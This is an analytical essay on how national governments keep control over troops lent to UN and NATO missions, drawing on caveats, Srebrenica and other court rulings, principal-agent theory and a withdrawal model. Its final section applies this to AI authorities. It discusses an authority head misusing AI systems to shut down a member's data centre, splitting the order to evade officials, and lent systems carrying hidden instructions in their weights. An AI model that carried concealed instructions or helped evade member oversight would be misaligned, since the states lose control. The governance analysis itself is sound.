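### Soldiers who stay in camp

If a company in northern Afghanistan stays in camp when NATO wants it on the road, an outside observer cannot tell why from its parked vehicles alone. Its government may have forbidden the trip, but the company may also have conflicting orders, as at Juba, or no helicopter to evacuate its wounded. Its captain may be afraid, or may honestly doubt that the order falls within the mandate. Saideman and Auerswald acknowledge that Germany's shortage of armoured helicopters and its procedures could limit its troops as much as formal caveats did.

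The causes also affect one another. A government that has not bought night-vision equipment may sensibly ban night operations, and lifting the ban without buying the equipment would achieve little.

A researcher could separate these causes better by following one army before and after a change in its rules. Canada's change in 2005 comes close to such a test, but its troops also moved from Kabul to Kandahar around that time, so they faced a different enemy and task. Comparing two contingents with similar equipment in the same sector would also help, if their governments disclosed the rules.

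### Bad orders that nobody counted

All these studies measure how national control hampers a mission, and hardly any look for abuse that it prevented. The UN evaluators counted attacks in which peacekeepers did not use force, but did not look for occasions when a contingent held back because a commander wanted to use force wrongly. Under Kingsley's standard, unity of effort, a refusal counts as a loss even if the order was terrible.

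Some of the same evidence can also be read in favor of national restrictions. The soldiers who feared a court martial for using too much force were slow to protect civilians, but they would presumably also have been slow to fire on civilians if ordered to. Henault's restrictions frustrated NATO, and he imposed them after Canadian soldiers had killed a prisoner. They were a safeguard against misconduct by Canada's own troops, though, and the studies do not show whether they prevented any.

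In September 2009, months after the defence minister had relaxed the restrictions on German troops, a German colonel called in an American air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, killing dozens of civilians. Saideman and Auerswald think the strike probably led Germany to tighten the restrictions again in practice. The old restrictions might not have stopped the colonel, who said he feared an attack on his base, so the deaths can't confidently be attributed to the change.

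The records that the 2015 panel asked for could help fill this gap. If force commanders recorded every refusal, along with the order and the reason given, researchers could study how many of the orders should have been refused. But the commanders would be documenting their own bad orders, so the records would also need to include the contingent's version.

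## Court rulings on who controlled the troops

A lawsuit over peacekeepers' conduct can produce much of the record that missions have failed to keep. Ministers and generals testify about who telephoned whom, and each side has a reason to challenge the other's account. The judges must then decide who controlled the troops, because that affects who is liable.

### Attribution and effective control

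Before a court can hold anyone liable for a wrongful act, it must decide whose act it was in law, a step lawyers call attribution. Attribution is usually simple for a soldier in a national army, whose official acts count as the state's. But a soldier on loan to the UN might be acting for the UN, the home state, or both.

The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who draft rules for the UN, proposed a test for such cases in Article 7 of its *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011). When a state places one of its organs, such as an army unit, at an international organisation's disposal, the organ's conduct counts as the organisation's if the organisation "exercises effective control over that conduct". The test applies to each act separately. A state that has handed over operational control of a battalion may still control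 one of the battalion's acts, for example if the defence minister telephones the commander and tells him to close a gate.

The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only "took note" of them in December 2011, according to *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations*. But judges have used them, and earlier drafts of them, as a guide to what international law already requires.

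### Kosovo and Iraq

In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights decided two cases about Kosovo together, *Behrami* and *Saramati*. According to the court's *Annual Report 2007*, unexploded cluster bombs had killed one child and injured another in an area under French control, and the family said French troops should have marked or defused them. In *Saramati*, the applicant complained about his detention by the NATO-led force, KFOR. The court can hear complaints only against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The UN has not joined, so the court could not hear the complaints if the acts were the UN's.

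The court attributed both the failure to clear the bombs and Saramati's detention to the UN. Clearing the bombs was the job of the civilian administration in Kosovo, which was plainly a UN body. The detention was harder to attribute because KFOR took its orders from NATO. The judges asked whether the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over KFOR, and decided that it had, because the Council had authorised the force, defined its mandate and required reports from it.

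Many lawyers thought this was the wrong test. The Council had authorised KFOR but did not run it, and the court itself accepted that NATO had effective command of operations. Individual countries also had considerable control. According to a law professor's introduction to *Behrami and Behrami v. France and Saramati v. France, Germany & Norway* (2007), each of KFOR's multinational brigades had a national commander who applied national rules of engagement. The UN did not accept the court's reasoning either. In 2008 the Secretary-General wrote that the UN was responsible only to the extent that it had effective operational control.

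The judges also worried that lawsuits against contributing states would interfere with UN operations. That concern is reasonable but irrelevant to who gave Saramati's jailers their orders, so the decision is weak evidence about control in the field.

Four years later the same court reached the opposite result for Iraq. British troops had held Hilal Al-Jedda, a dual Iraqi and British national, in Basra for more than three years without charge. Britain argued that his detention was the UN's act, because the Security Council had authorised the multinational force in Iraq. In *Al-Jedda* (2011) the court rejected this argument, holding that the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control over the force, so the detention was Britain's act. British and American troops had invaded Iraq before the Council authorised the force, and the authorisation did not change the two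 countries' command over them.

The court distinguished the two situations by their legal history. In Kosovo, the Council had authorised the force before it arrived and had set up a UN administration alongside it. But in both places, the officer who could have ordered a prisoner's release was outside the UN's chain of command.

### Srebrenica in July 1995

The Dutch courts had a much more detailed record. Srebrenica, one of the UN's safe areas, was a town in eastern Bosnia where Muslims had taken refuge from Bosnian Serb forces. In 1993 UN commanders estimated that deterring attacks on all the safe areas would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Security Council chose a "light option" of about 7,600. From 1994 a Dutch battalion, known as Dutchbat, guarded Srebrenica. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) found that the Netherlands had given the UN operational control of Dutchbat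 and kept the usual powers over discipline, personnel and withdrawal.

Bosnian Serb troops under General Ratko Mladić attacked Srebrenica on 6 July 1995. Dutchbat asked several times for air support, which needed the consent of both the UN and NATO. Aircraft dropped bombs only on the afternoon of 11 July, less than two hours before the town fell. At least 20,000 refugees fled to the battalion's base in an abandoned factory at Potočari, five kilometres away. About 5,000 got into the compound, and the rest stayed outside in an area the Dutch had marked off with tape and armoured vehicles.

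That evening in Zagreb, the UN's force commander, General Janvier, met the chief of the Dutch defence staff and the deputy commander of the Dutch army. They agreed to evacuate the battalion and the refugees. The next afternoon, buses arrived on Mladić's orders. Dutch soldiers led the refugees to the buses in groups, and Mladić's men pulled the Muslim men out of the line. That day and night, Dutch soldiers found bodies and heard single shots at intervals. The evacuation resumed in the morning, and by the evening of 13 July the refugees had gone, including about 350 men who had been inside the compound. Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 7,000 Muslim men and boys from the safe area, most of them within a few days. International courts have ruled that this was genocide.

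Dutch officers held senior posts in all the UN headquarters above the battalion, so it was not always obvious whether they were giving orders for the UN or for the Netherlands. Brigadier General Nicolai, the chief of staff in Sarajevo, was Dutch, as were the chief of staff in Zagreb and the deputy commander in Tuzla. On 9 July Nicolai signed an order, written in Dutch, for the battalion to block the Serb advance. He was acting for the UN, but a Dutch lieutenant colonel reading the order might not have given much thought to that distinction.

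The UN and the Dutch government also both put the safety of their troops first. In May the UN commander in Bosnia passed on a directive that carrying out the mandate was "secondary to the security of UN personnel". On 10 July the Dutch defence minister, Joris Voorhoeve, said on television that commanders should above all avoid casualties among their troops. A Dutch soldier who abandoned an observation post under fire could have been following the UN directive or the minister's wishes.

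### The interpreter's family

Hasan Nuhanović worked at the base as an interpreter for UN military observers. His parents and younger brother Muhamed had taken refuge in the compound. Nuhanović had a UN pass and could leave with the battalion, but its deputy commander, Major Franken, refused to add Muhamed to the list of local staff because Muhamed had no pass. On the evening of 13 July, the family had to leave. Franken told the father he could stay because he had helped represent the refugees in talks with Mladić, but the father chose to leave with his wife and son. All three were killed. Relatives of Rizo Mustafić, an electrician who worked for the battalion and also died after leaving the compound, brought a parallel case.

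In 2008 the District Court in The Hague dismissed the claims. It held that Dutchbat's acts were the UN's alone, because the Netherlands had transferred command. The state might have been responsible if it had told the battalion to ignore UN orders, but not if it had only given instructions parallel to the UN's.

In *Gerechtshof 's-Gravenhage, 05-07-2011, BR5388, 200.020.174/01 (Engelse vertaling)* (2011), the Court of Appeal in The Hague looked at what had happened after the transfer. It thought it implausible that two of the highest-ranking Dutch officers had gone to Zagreb just to hear what Janvier would decide. The decision to evacuate was joint, and the Dutch government then gave further instructions. Voorhoeve told his staff that Dutchbat must not cooperate in any separate treatment of the men. Nicolai faxed an order about the battalion's departure to the Dutch defence ministry to ask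 whether the government could accept it. He testified that he normally took orders only from the UN, but that when the Dutch government said something like this, "as a military officer you just carry it out".

The judges concluded that the Netherlands had effective control over how Dutchbat treated the family. They didn't decide whether the UN also had control, because more than one body can have effective control over the same act. In *Dual Attribution*, Nollkaemper noted that the ruling departed from the European Court's case law.

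The Supreme Court upheld the appeal court's decision in 2013. It applied Article 7 and agreed that an act could be attributed to both the state and the UN, so the appeal court could leave the UN's share open, according to Opinio Juris' *Supreme Court Decision Rendered in Dutchbat Case* (2013). The state had also asked judges to show restraint in reviewing what soldiers did under such pressure. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2013) replied that judges should allow for the pressure, but that the restraint the state wanted would leave them almost nothing to review. The Netherlands was therefore responsible for the deaths of Mustafić and of Nuhanović's father and brother. The International Crimes Database's *The State of the Netherlands v. Hasan Nuhanović* describes this as the first time an individual government was held responsible for its peacekeepers' conduct under a UN mandate.

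These rulings are good evidence that national control can be real while a battalion is still formally under UN command. They are weaker evidence of how effective that control was. The appeal judges had no doubt that Dutchbat would have obeyed an instruction from The Hague to keep the family in the compound. But when Nicolai passed on Voorhoeve's instruction about the men, the battalion's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Karremans, apparently replied that there were hardly any men there. Karremans never confirmed receiving the instruction, and the separation went ahead. A more specific order might have worked better, but the government was far away and relied on officers at the base for information.

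### The 2019 ruling and its ten per cent

The Mothers of Srebrenica, a foundation representing about 6,000 surviving relatives, brought a much broader claim. It argued that Dutchbat had done too little to stop the Serb advance and had wrongly helped with the evacuation.

The Supreme Court held that, until 11 p.m. on 11 July, Dutchbat had acted under the UN's command without effective control by the Netherlands, so the state was not liable for the fall of the town. The court held that the state had effective control from then on, because it and the UN had jointly decided to evacuate.

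The court found that the facts the foundation relied on did not establish national control during the earlier period. Voorhoeve had told commanders to avoid casualties, but the court held that a general instruction about all of a unit's conduct does not amount to control over a particular act. The state had also kept its powers of discipline and criminal jurisdiction, and it might have been in a position to prevent what Dutchbat did, but the court considered neither sufficient.

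In 2011 the appeal judges had treated the power to prevent an act as relevant to effective control. The stricter 2019 test came from a different set of articles, on the responsibility of states, which attribute a group's conduct to a state if the group acts on that state's instructions or under its direction or control. Lawyers generally apply this rule to private groups such as the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, whom the United States financed in the 1980s. The Supreme Court applied it to Dutchbat because neither side disputed that the battalion was legally an organ of the UN.

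The court then held that, after 11 p.m. on 11 July, the Dutch were entitled to keep guiding the refugees who were outside the compound to the buses. Mladić's troops would have taken the men anyway, and without the guidance women and children might have been trampled. But Mladić's troops did not know about the 350 men inside the compound, so Dutchbat should have warned the men and let them choose whether to stay.

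The men would probably have died even if they had stayed, since Mladić's troops would almost certainly have found them. The appeal court had put their chance of escape at 30 per cent. The Supreme Court reduced this to 10 per cent and limited the state's liability to that share of the relatives' losses. The percentage measures the chance of escape the men lost, not how control was divided between the Netherlands and the UN.

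### How withdrawal changed the chain of command

The Netherlands could have recalled Dutchbat at any time from 1994 on. The court found that this power did not give it control over the battalion's day-to-day actions, and that it gained effective control only when it took part in the decision to evacuate.

The Court of Appeal's 2011 ruling explains the change better than the later one. Dutchbat's UN mission was over once the town had fallen. Bringing soldiers home is a national matter, and because the evacuation of the refugees was part of the same operation, the Dutch government gained a say over that too. Nicolai said he "kind of had a double role".

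This is fairly encouraging for a government that wants to restrain a commander. The soldiers began taking instructions from The Hague without a new oath or a formal transfer back to national command. If a government recalled its battalion from an abusive commander, the battalion's officers would probably switch at least as quickly, because they would soon return to the army that employs them.

But Janvier wanted the evacuation too, so Srebrenica shows how control shifts when the international commander and the government agree. It is less clear what would have happened if Janvier had ordered Dutchbat to stay and fight. Control also shifted after the town had fallen, when little of the original mission remained.

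The stricter test also gives governments a reason not to intervene. Suppose two governments learn that a force commander plans to expel civilians from a camp. One orders its battalion to keep the gates open, and the other does nothing. If the first battalion mishandles the situation and people die, its government may be liable because it took control. The second government can say that its soldiers were acting for the UN, although under the 2011 approach its power to prevent the expulsion would have counted against it.

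The stricter rule has some merit, because every contributing state can threaten to withdraw its troops. If the ability to do so were enough to make a state liable, few governments might lend troops at all. Governments also worry about more than legal liability. The Dutch cabinet resigned over Srebrenica in 2002, years before any court ordered the Dutch state to pay.

### The UN's immunity from suit

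The relatives also wanted to sue the UN, but it has immunity from national courts. The Supreme Court confirmed this in April 2012, as its advocate general noted in *the State of the Netherlands v. Hasan Nuhanović* (Vlas, 2013). The European Court of Human Rights later held that the immunity did not violate the relatives' right to a fair trial.

The UN's immunity affects the evidence as well as the compensation. The Netherlands had a strong reason to argue that the UN was in charge, because winning that argument would end the case, and the UN was not a party to give its own account. Judges who knew that the relatives had nobody else to sue may also have been readier to find Dutch control. Even if they were, the 2019 ruling still left many families without a remedy, including those of men who had fled into the woods and never reached the base.

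The Dutch cases drew on a parliamentary inquiry, a long historical study and testimony from war crimes trials, all about a few days of one battalion's deployment. Few other contingents have left such a record. Most disputes between a force commander and a government that sent troops harm nobody who could sue, or harm people who cannot find a lawyer in that government's country. Even for Srebrenica, the Supreme Court ruled 18 and 24 years after the events, far too late to restrain a commander still in office.

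## Theory on when divided command makes an authority removable

Whether a sitting commander can be removed depends on what each member state can do and whether it needs the others' consent. Economists and political scientists study this by extending principal-agent theory to agents with several principals.

### Separate principals and collective ones

Hawkins, Lake and colleagues point out in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006) that some people call the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund runaway bureaucracies, while others call them tools of the powerful. Either could be true of a given international organisation, depending on which states can reward or punish its staff and how they have to do so.

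An agent has multiple principals if it has a separate contract with each of them. Auerswald and colleagues give the example of an American government agency, which Congress and the President can each monitor, reward and punish without the other's consent. A collective principal has several members who share one contract with the agent and must agree among themselves before changing it. *Politics of Collective Principals* gives legislatures and international organisations as examples.

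If the members of a collective principal cannot agree, even a bad agent keeps its job and its old instructions. Deadlock gives less protection to an agent with multiple principals, because a dissatisfied principal can act alone.

A contingent answers separately to its own government, which can promote its officers, court-martial them or bring them home without asking the other contributors. It also answers to the UN, which is a collective principal because the members of the Security Council have to agree on a mandate before the mission can give any orders. Auerswald and colleagues call this mixture a hybrid.

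The Secretary-General has only the collective tie. Under the Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. The Charter contains no procedure for dismissal. In 1950 the Soviet Union, angry about the Korean War, vetoed a new term for Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, but the Assembly extended his term by three years. The Soviet government then refused to deal with him, and he announced his resignation in 1952. In 1996 the United States alone blocked a second term for Boutros-Ghali. A single permanent member can therefore veto a Secretary-General's reappointment, or make the job very unpleasant, but it cannot dismiss one mid-term.

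Auerswald and colleagues expected an agent with both kinds of principal to follow the single government. A government usually gives clearer orders than a committee, watches more closely and has more power over the agent's career. They tested this on General Clark's command during the Kosovo war. Once the bombing started, NATO's council could not agree whether to escalate or pause, so it sent Clark few new orders. The White House approved the targets for each day's attacks. After the war, the Pentagon brought Clark home early and forced him to retire.

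Even so, Washington could end Clark's career but still had to find out what he was doing. In Bosnia, before the Kosovo war, he had told his officers to be more aggressive but to keep the strategy off paper, because it would be "dead" once it circulated. The evidence also comes from only one war, in which the United States supplied most of the alliance's combat power. A smaller contributor might have had less influence over Clark, though it would have had just as much over its own contingent.

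Monitoring an agent costs money, and separate principals may each leave it to the others. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models legislators who can each pay to inspect an agency's work, but the others also learn what the inspection finds. Suppose an audit of a force would cost $6 million and be worth $2 million to each of ten states. Together they would gain $14 million after paying for the audit, but none of them would pay for it alone. Contributing states partly avoid this problem because their own officers are in the force and talk to their capitals anyway.

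### What economists assume about common agents

Economists call an agent that several principals try to influence a common agent. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) assume that the principals can see the outcome but not the agent's action. Each principal therefore offers payments that depend on the outcome, and all make their offers at the same time without consulting one another. The agent adds up the offers and chooses an action, or declines to take part. One of their examples is a firm that pays taxes to several levels of government, each of which wants to influence how much the firm pollutes.

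In this model, each principal can undo what the others have offered. Suppose one state promises a commander a bonus of 10 if a road stays open, but another state wants him to guard a town instead. The second state can impose a penalty of 10 if the road stays open, which cancels the bonus, and then add a reward for the town's safety. The offers are in equilibrium when no principal would gain from changing the commander's total incentives in this way.

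Bernheim and Whinston prove that in any equilibrium the principals as a group pay the lowest possible price for the action they get, though it may be the wrong action. If being unable to see the agent's effort would hurt the principals even when they cooperated, it will generally hurt them more when they don't.

One of their assumptions that bears on removal is that principals who decide together count as a single principal. A company's stockholders may disagree about its aims, for example, but a fixed procedure produces one decision on the manager's pay. Their results apply to states that each have a separate tie to the agent, not to states that must first agree on a joint decision, as when they choose a Secretary-General.

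They also assume that any principal can keep the agent from taking part by threatening a large enough penalty. As a result, there is always an equilibrium in which the agent does nothing, because if all the other principals offer very bad terms, the last one has no reason to offer good ones. A military force built on this assumption would be easy to remove, since any government could shut it down, but it would struggle to get any work done.

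Real contributing governments have less power than this. Each can withdraw its own contingent, but the commander keeps the others. Whether withdrawals can remove the commander depends on how many contingents the force can lose and still operate.

### Proposals for a force loyal to the UN alone

Several people have proposed ending soldiers' ties to their governments. In September 1948, eleven days after assassins killed the UN's mediator in Palestine, Secretary-General Trygve Lie asked the General Assembly for a United Nations Guard. The Secretary-General would recruit 300 permanent guards and 500 reservists as members of his own staff (United Nations, 1948). Each would accept Article 100 of the Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. The guards would protect UN missions and watch over places that a truce had put off limits. They would carry only light weapons,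 have no power of arrest, and need the host country's consent.

Even the proposed United Nations Guard alarmed the Soviet Union and its allies. They argued that Lie was creating an armed force outside Article 43, and so bypassing the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The U.S. State Department had thought the Soviet Union might support the proposal. In April 1949 the Assembly voted 47 to 6 to have a committee study it, according to the voting record for the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Guard* (1949). Lie then reduced the proposal to a field service of up to 300 people and a panel of observers.

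In The New York Review of Books in June 1993, Brian Urquhart, a former UN under-secretary-general, made a much stronger proposal for an elite volunteer force that would fight, if necessary, at an early stage of a conflict. He proposed it because governments were reluctant to risk their soldiers in Bosnia. The Security Council would have exclusive authority over the force, and the Secretary-General would direct it day to day. Urquhart cited an estimate that 5,000 light infantry would cost about $380 million a year. He admitted that until recently he would have argued against the idea.

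He thought governments would keep enough control because the Council would have to authorise each deployment. A permanent member could therefore have prevented a deployment, but once the force was in the field, no government could have recalled its own citizens from it. If the authorisation had no end date, a permanent member could have kept the force there by vetoing any resolution to withdraw it.

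The plan appealed to its supporters mainly because it avoided national control. EarthAction's *A United Nations That Can Prevent Mass Murder* (1998) complained that major countries had blocked every serious plan because they cared more about their own military freedom than about preventing bloodshed. Anthony Parsons, a former British ambassador to the UN, had in mind the French Foreign Legion and the Gurkhas, whose soldiers fight for their unit rather than out of patriotism.

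Critics worried about the same feature. Gareth Evans, then Australia's foreign minister, replied in The New York Review of Books that developing countries would be reluctant to let the Security Council call up its own force without first assembling the usual multinational group. He expected the permanent members to be wary of the Secretary-General controlling it day to day. He also thought even this modest force could cost well over $1 billion a year, because it would need about 15,000 support personnel.

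Robert Oakley, a former American envoy to Somalia, wrote in The New York Review of Books that most states would probably rather lend their own troops than see the UN with an independent force. By his account, UN troops defeated the secession of Katanga in the Congo only after someone "conveniently" cut their communications with New York. This let the field commander act without the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would have used its veto. Oakley told the story to argue for trusting commanders in the field, but a government worried about abuse could reasonably conclude that a collective principal is easy to evade for the few days that matter.

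Some of the opposition to a ready force had little to do with abuse. Sadruddin Aga Khan, a former UN High Commissioner for Refugees, thought opponents really feared that it would compel the Council to act in crises the Council preferred to ignore.

In 2006 Urquhart and others launched a new version, the UN Emergency Peace Service. Lee, in *At the UN, a Commando Unit to Quickly Stop Genocide is Proposed*, described a force of 12,000 individually recruited soldiers that could deploy within 48 hours and would cost $2 billion to start and $900 million a year after that. Herro (2018) puts its size at around 15,000, including police and civilians.

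The UN has never created a standing force of this kind. Herro attributes this partly to weak campaigning, but also to fears that someone would use the force for unintended purposes. Some critics worried instead that a small force would soon depend on national armies again and so return to state control.

Both doubts may be right, depending on the size of the force. Member states could probably have stopped Urquhart's force without any power of recall. Its few thousand light infantry could not have held out against a serious national army, Urquhart himself expected them to need air and naval support from governments, and the General Assembly could have refused to pay them. It is much less clear that member states could have stopped the UN legion of 250,000 that the American politician Harold Stassen once proposed. The more self-sufficient a force is, the more control member states lose by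 giving up the power to recall their soldiers.

### Rival armed forces and coups

Rulers who fear a coup often divide their own forces on purpose, building up a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia to balance the regular army. This is called counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018) studied its effects in *Preventing Coups d’état*, using sixteen case studies and data on many countries' security forces over time. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. This could matter a lot, since nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*.

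Rival forces might hinder plotters by making it harder for them to coordinate, or by including soldiers who have a reason to resist. De Bruin's evidence points mainly to the second explanation.

Counterbalancing also frequently provokes the coups it is meant to prevent, according to a paper by De Bruin summarised in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War*. Her later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), attributes new coup attempts to resentment in the regular army.

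An international force resembles a counterbalanced army because its contingents have separate budgets, career paths and superiors. If De Bruin is right about the mechanism, a commander who tried to take over a mission would struggle mainly because many officers would lose by joining in, more than because of incompatible radios and languages. Resentment would presumably be a smaller problem than in a national army, since few of a UN commander's troops owe their careers to that post.

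The comparison is imperfect because counterbalancing protects whoever is in power. A presidential guard that defeats a coup may be keeping a tyrant in office. In an international force, the contingents answer to outside governments, so they can restrain the force's leader as well as any rebels. But no one coordinates those governments, and some may not act.

### A model with ten contingents

Suppose, as a simple model, that ten states each lend a contingent of equal size. Each state withdraws with probability 0.6 if the commander abuses the force, and with probability 0.1 in an ordinary dispute over lawful work. The states decide independently, and the force has to stop if four or more leave. These probabilities are invented for illustration, so only the comparisons between cases matter.

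If each state leaves with probability p, the chance that exactly k of the ten leave is C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k states from ten. Under abuse, where p = 0.6, the chance that exactly three leave is 120 × 0.6³ × 0.4⁷, or 4.2 per cent, and the chance that three or fewer leave is 5.5 per cent. In the remaining 94.5 per cent of cases, at least four leave and the abuse stops. The same calculation with p = 0.1 gives wrongful stops in 1.3 per cent of ordinary disputes.

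The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| What stops the force | Abuse stopped (%) | Lawful work stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one exit | Over 99.9 | 65 |
| Three exits | 98.8 | 7.0 |
| Four exits | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| Five exits | 83.4 | 0.2 |
| Nine exits | 4.6 | Almost nothing |
| Four exits, with the states acting as two blocs of five | 84 | 19 |

A force that one exit can stop is close to useless, much like the one in which any principal can veto participation. Requiring four exits instead reduces protection against abuse by about five percentage points but prevents nearly all the wrongful stops.

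The same numbers can be applied to a collective principal, in which the ten states vote on whether to dismiss the commander. Suppose each state is as likely to vote for dismissal as it was to withdraw. If the vote must be unanimous, they dismiss an abusive commander in only 0.6 per cent of cases. If six votes are enough, they do so in 63 per cent, and they wrongly dismiss a lawful commander in roughly one dispute in 7,000. Majority voting therefore does fairly well in the model, but the model omits its weakness, which is that dismissal works only if the commander then leaves.

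### Four conditions for removal

States that withdraw what they have lent to a force can remove its leader only if the force needs those contributions and the leader would find them hard to replace. The soldiers must also be loyal to their home states, and each state must decide independently of the others whether to withdraw.

If any two contingents can carry on alone, nine states have to leave to stop the force, and the chance of stopping abuse falls to 4.6 per cent. A leader can also lower the chance by recruiting more troops than the work requires. In the basic case the force needs seven contingents. If it had fifteen, nine would have to leave, and the chance would fall to 61 per cent.

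A force is safer if it needs most of its contributors but no particular one. Suppose the force still stops if any four of its ten states withdraw, but one of the ten also supplies all the air transport and can stop it alone. The chance of stopping abuse rises only from 94.5 to 96 per cent, while wrongful stops rise from 1.3 to 10.7 per cent.

A leader can undo an exit by replacing the contingent that left. If the leader has an even chance of doing so quickly each time, the effective probability of an exit under abuse drops from 0.6 to 0.3, and exits stop the abuse in only 35 per cent of cases. A replacement that arrives after six months may be too late to save the leader. An AI model that the leader could copy in hours would be a much easier replacement than a battalion.

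Disloyalty has the same effect in the model. If half the recalled contingents stay with the leader, the chance is again 35 per cent. It falls to 5 per cent if the leader also replaces half of those that go. In a force of individually recruited volunteers, a recall has no effect, however many governments object.

When the states act as two blocs, both results get worse. If states decide independently, an average of six leave under abuse and one leaves in an ordinary dispute, so a threshold of four separates the two situations well. With two blocs there are only two decisions, and one mistaken bloc is enough to stop lawful work. The leader also needs to bribe or frighten fewer governments. The danger comes from states that follow an ally or a paymaster regardless of the evidence. States leaving together because they have all seen good evidence of abuse is not a problem, and the figure of 0.6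 already reflects it.

The model assumes that governments can tell abuse from an ordinary dispute. If they react the same way to both, no threshold will separate the two. If nobody pays for monitoring and each government misses half the abuses, the chance of stopping abuse falls to 35 per cent again, while wrongful stops stay as common as before. Most actual exits from UN missions had nothing to do with abuse, which suggests that a gap as wide as 0.6 to 0.1 may be optimistic.

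Ordinary disputes are also much more frequent than attempts to seize a force. If each dispute carries a 1.3 per cent risk of a wrongful stop, the chance of at least one over twenty disputes is 23 per cent. If one exit is enough to cause a stop, the chance is 88 per cent after two disputes.

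## Ways to tie an authority's AI systems to member states

A soldier already depends on a home state, but the founders of an AI authority would have to build that dependence into the AI system or the machinery that runs it. Most parts of the military arrangement have a rough counterpart for AI systems.

| Lent troops | AI counterpart | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | Custody of the weights and control of training | Several parties can hold identical weights, but only one army employs a soldier |
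| Operational control | The right to give the system tasks for a stated purpose and period | The authority can cut a task into pieces that look harmless |
| Caveats | Limits that training or the chips impose on the system | Whoever retrains the system may remove them |
| Red card | A channel through which the system, or an official watching it, can decline a task and alert the member states | The authority's head may control the channel |
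| Supplies from home | Chips, electricity and maintenance | Chips keep working for years after delivery |
| Recall | Ending the permission to run | Copies that run without permission carry on |

The table leaves out pay, promotion and courts martial. The closest substitute for these in an AI system would be a disposition produced by training, and whoever controlled the training would control the disposition.

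### Proposals and working technology

Several recent proposals contain parts of such an arrangement. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research group calls work in progress, describes a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States and eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would spread the data centres over their territories and divide control of the encrypted weights. The project is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that states founded in the 1960s to own a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommended Intelsat over the more usual models, the Manhattan Project and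 the physics laboratory CERN, on the grounds that people would probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a draft treaty to stop such development. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of AI training runs and monitor the world's AI chips. Its technical body would supervise other people's AI systems rather than run its own.

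A third group of writers has worked on the chips themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip, which would check what the chip is doing and could enforce rules on it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes ways to build this "guarantee processor" and the sealed enclosure that would protect it from tampering. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rival states might use it.

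Some of the components already exist. Encryption is routine, and so is splitting a key among several holders. Security processors exist too, but Aarne and Petrie think commercial designs would often be too weak for high-stakes verification between states. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that chip mechanisms able to resist covert attacks by a competent state were still two to five years away.

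Forethought bases its argument on Intelsat, and Scher and colleagues base theirs mainly on arms-control treaties. Neither makes the comparison with lent battalions, so its weaknesses should not count against them.

### The head's order

Suppose five states, A to E, set up an authority to watch for banned AI research. Its AI systems monitor the members' data centres over remote connections and can use the same connections to shut a data centre down. The mandate allows a shutdown only after a council of the five members has found a violation.

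E's government has begun asking how the authority's head spends the budget. The head orders the authority's AI systems to disable E's largest data centre. The council has made no finding and doesn't know about the order. What happens next depends on how the founders tied the systems to the member states.

### Each state lends its own system

In the arrangement closest to a UN force, each state would train its own system and run it in a data centre at home. The authority would send tasks over a secure connection and receive the results without ever holding the weights. In each lending state, an official acting as a national contingent commander would see the incoming tasks and could refuse them. A state would recall its system by no longer answering the authority's requests, and if all five did so, the authority's head would have no systems to run.

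On Monday the head leaves out E's system and sends the order to the other four. Officials in A and B look up the mandate and refuse. But the head needs only one of the four to comply, because a single system with the right access codes can shut down a data centre, whereas a single battalion can seldom carry out a whole operation. If each state refuses an abusive order with probability 0.6, the invented figure from the model with ten contingents, the chance that all four refuse is 0.6⁴, or 13 per cent.

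The founders could improve on this by requiring several systems to carry out a shutdown. For example, they could split the access codes so that three of the four systems must take part. Two refusals would then stop the order, and the chance of at least two is 82 per cent.

A careful head might disguise the order by splitting it into tasks for different states' systems. One state's system could list the software in E's data centre, another could work out which command would stop the cooling, and a third could send that command as part of a "routine test". None of the officials would see the whole plan unless their governments compared records, so the states would want to share a log of every task.

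Most states have no advanced AI system to lend. A small state could rent one, but the supplier could alter it or switch it off, so the system would be tied to the supplier's government instead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as one collective approver for chip rules, and the same approach could work here. Ten small states might pay for a system together and vote on when to recall it, though they would risk deadlock. States can also contribute things other than AI. Forethought chose some of its founding members for their place in the semiconductor supply chain, and concedes that the resulting group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

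Lending a system also gives a state a way to interfere. The state might train the system to send inspection data home, or to overlook violations in the state's own data centres. The UN requires an officer to report a telephone call from the ministry, but a system could carry its instructions in its weights, leaving no call to report. The other members could forbid every system to inspect the state that lent it. They could also test each system before accepting it, though they might still miss a well-hidden instruction.

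The most serious objection is probably that this design gives each of the five states its own powerful system. If they founded the authority to keep such systems under common supervision, that may be what they wanted to avoid.

### One system that honours each state's limits

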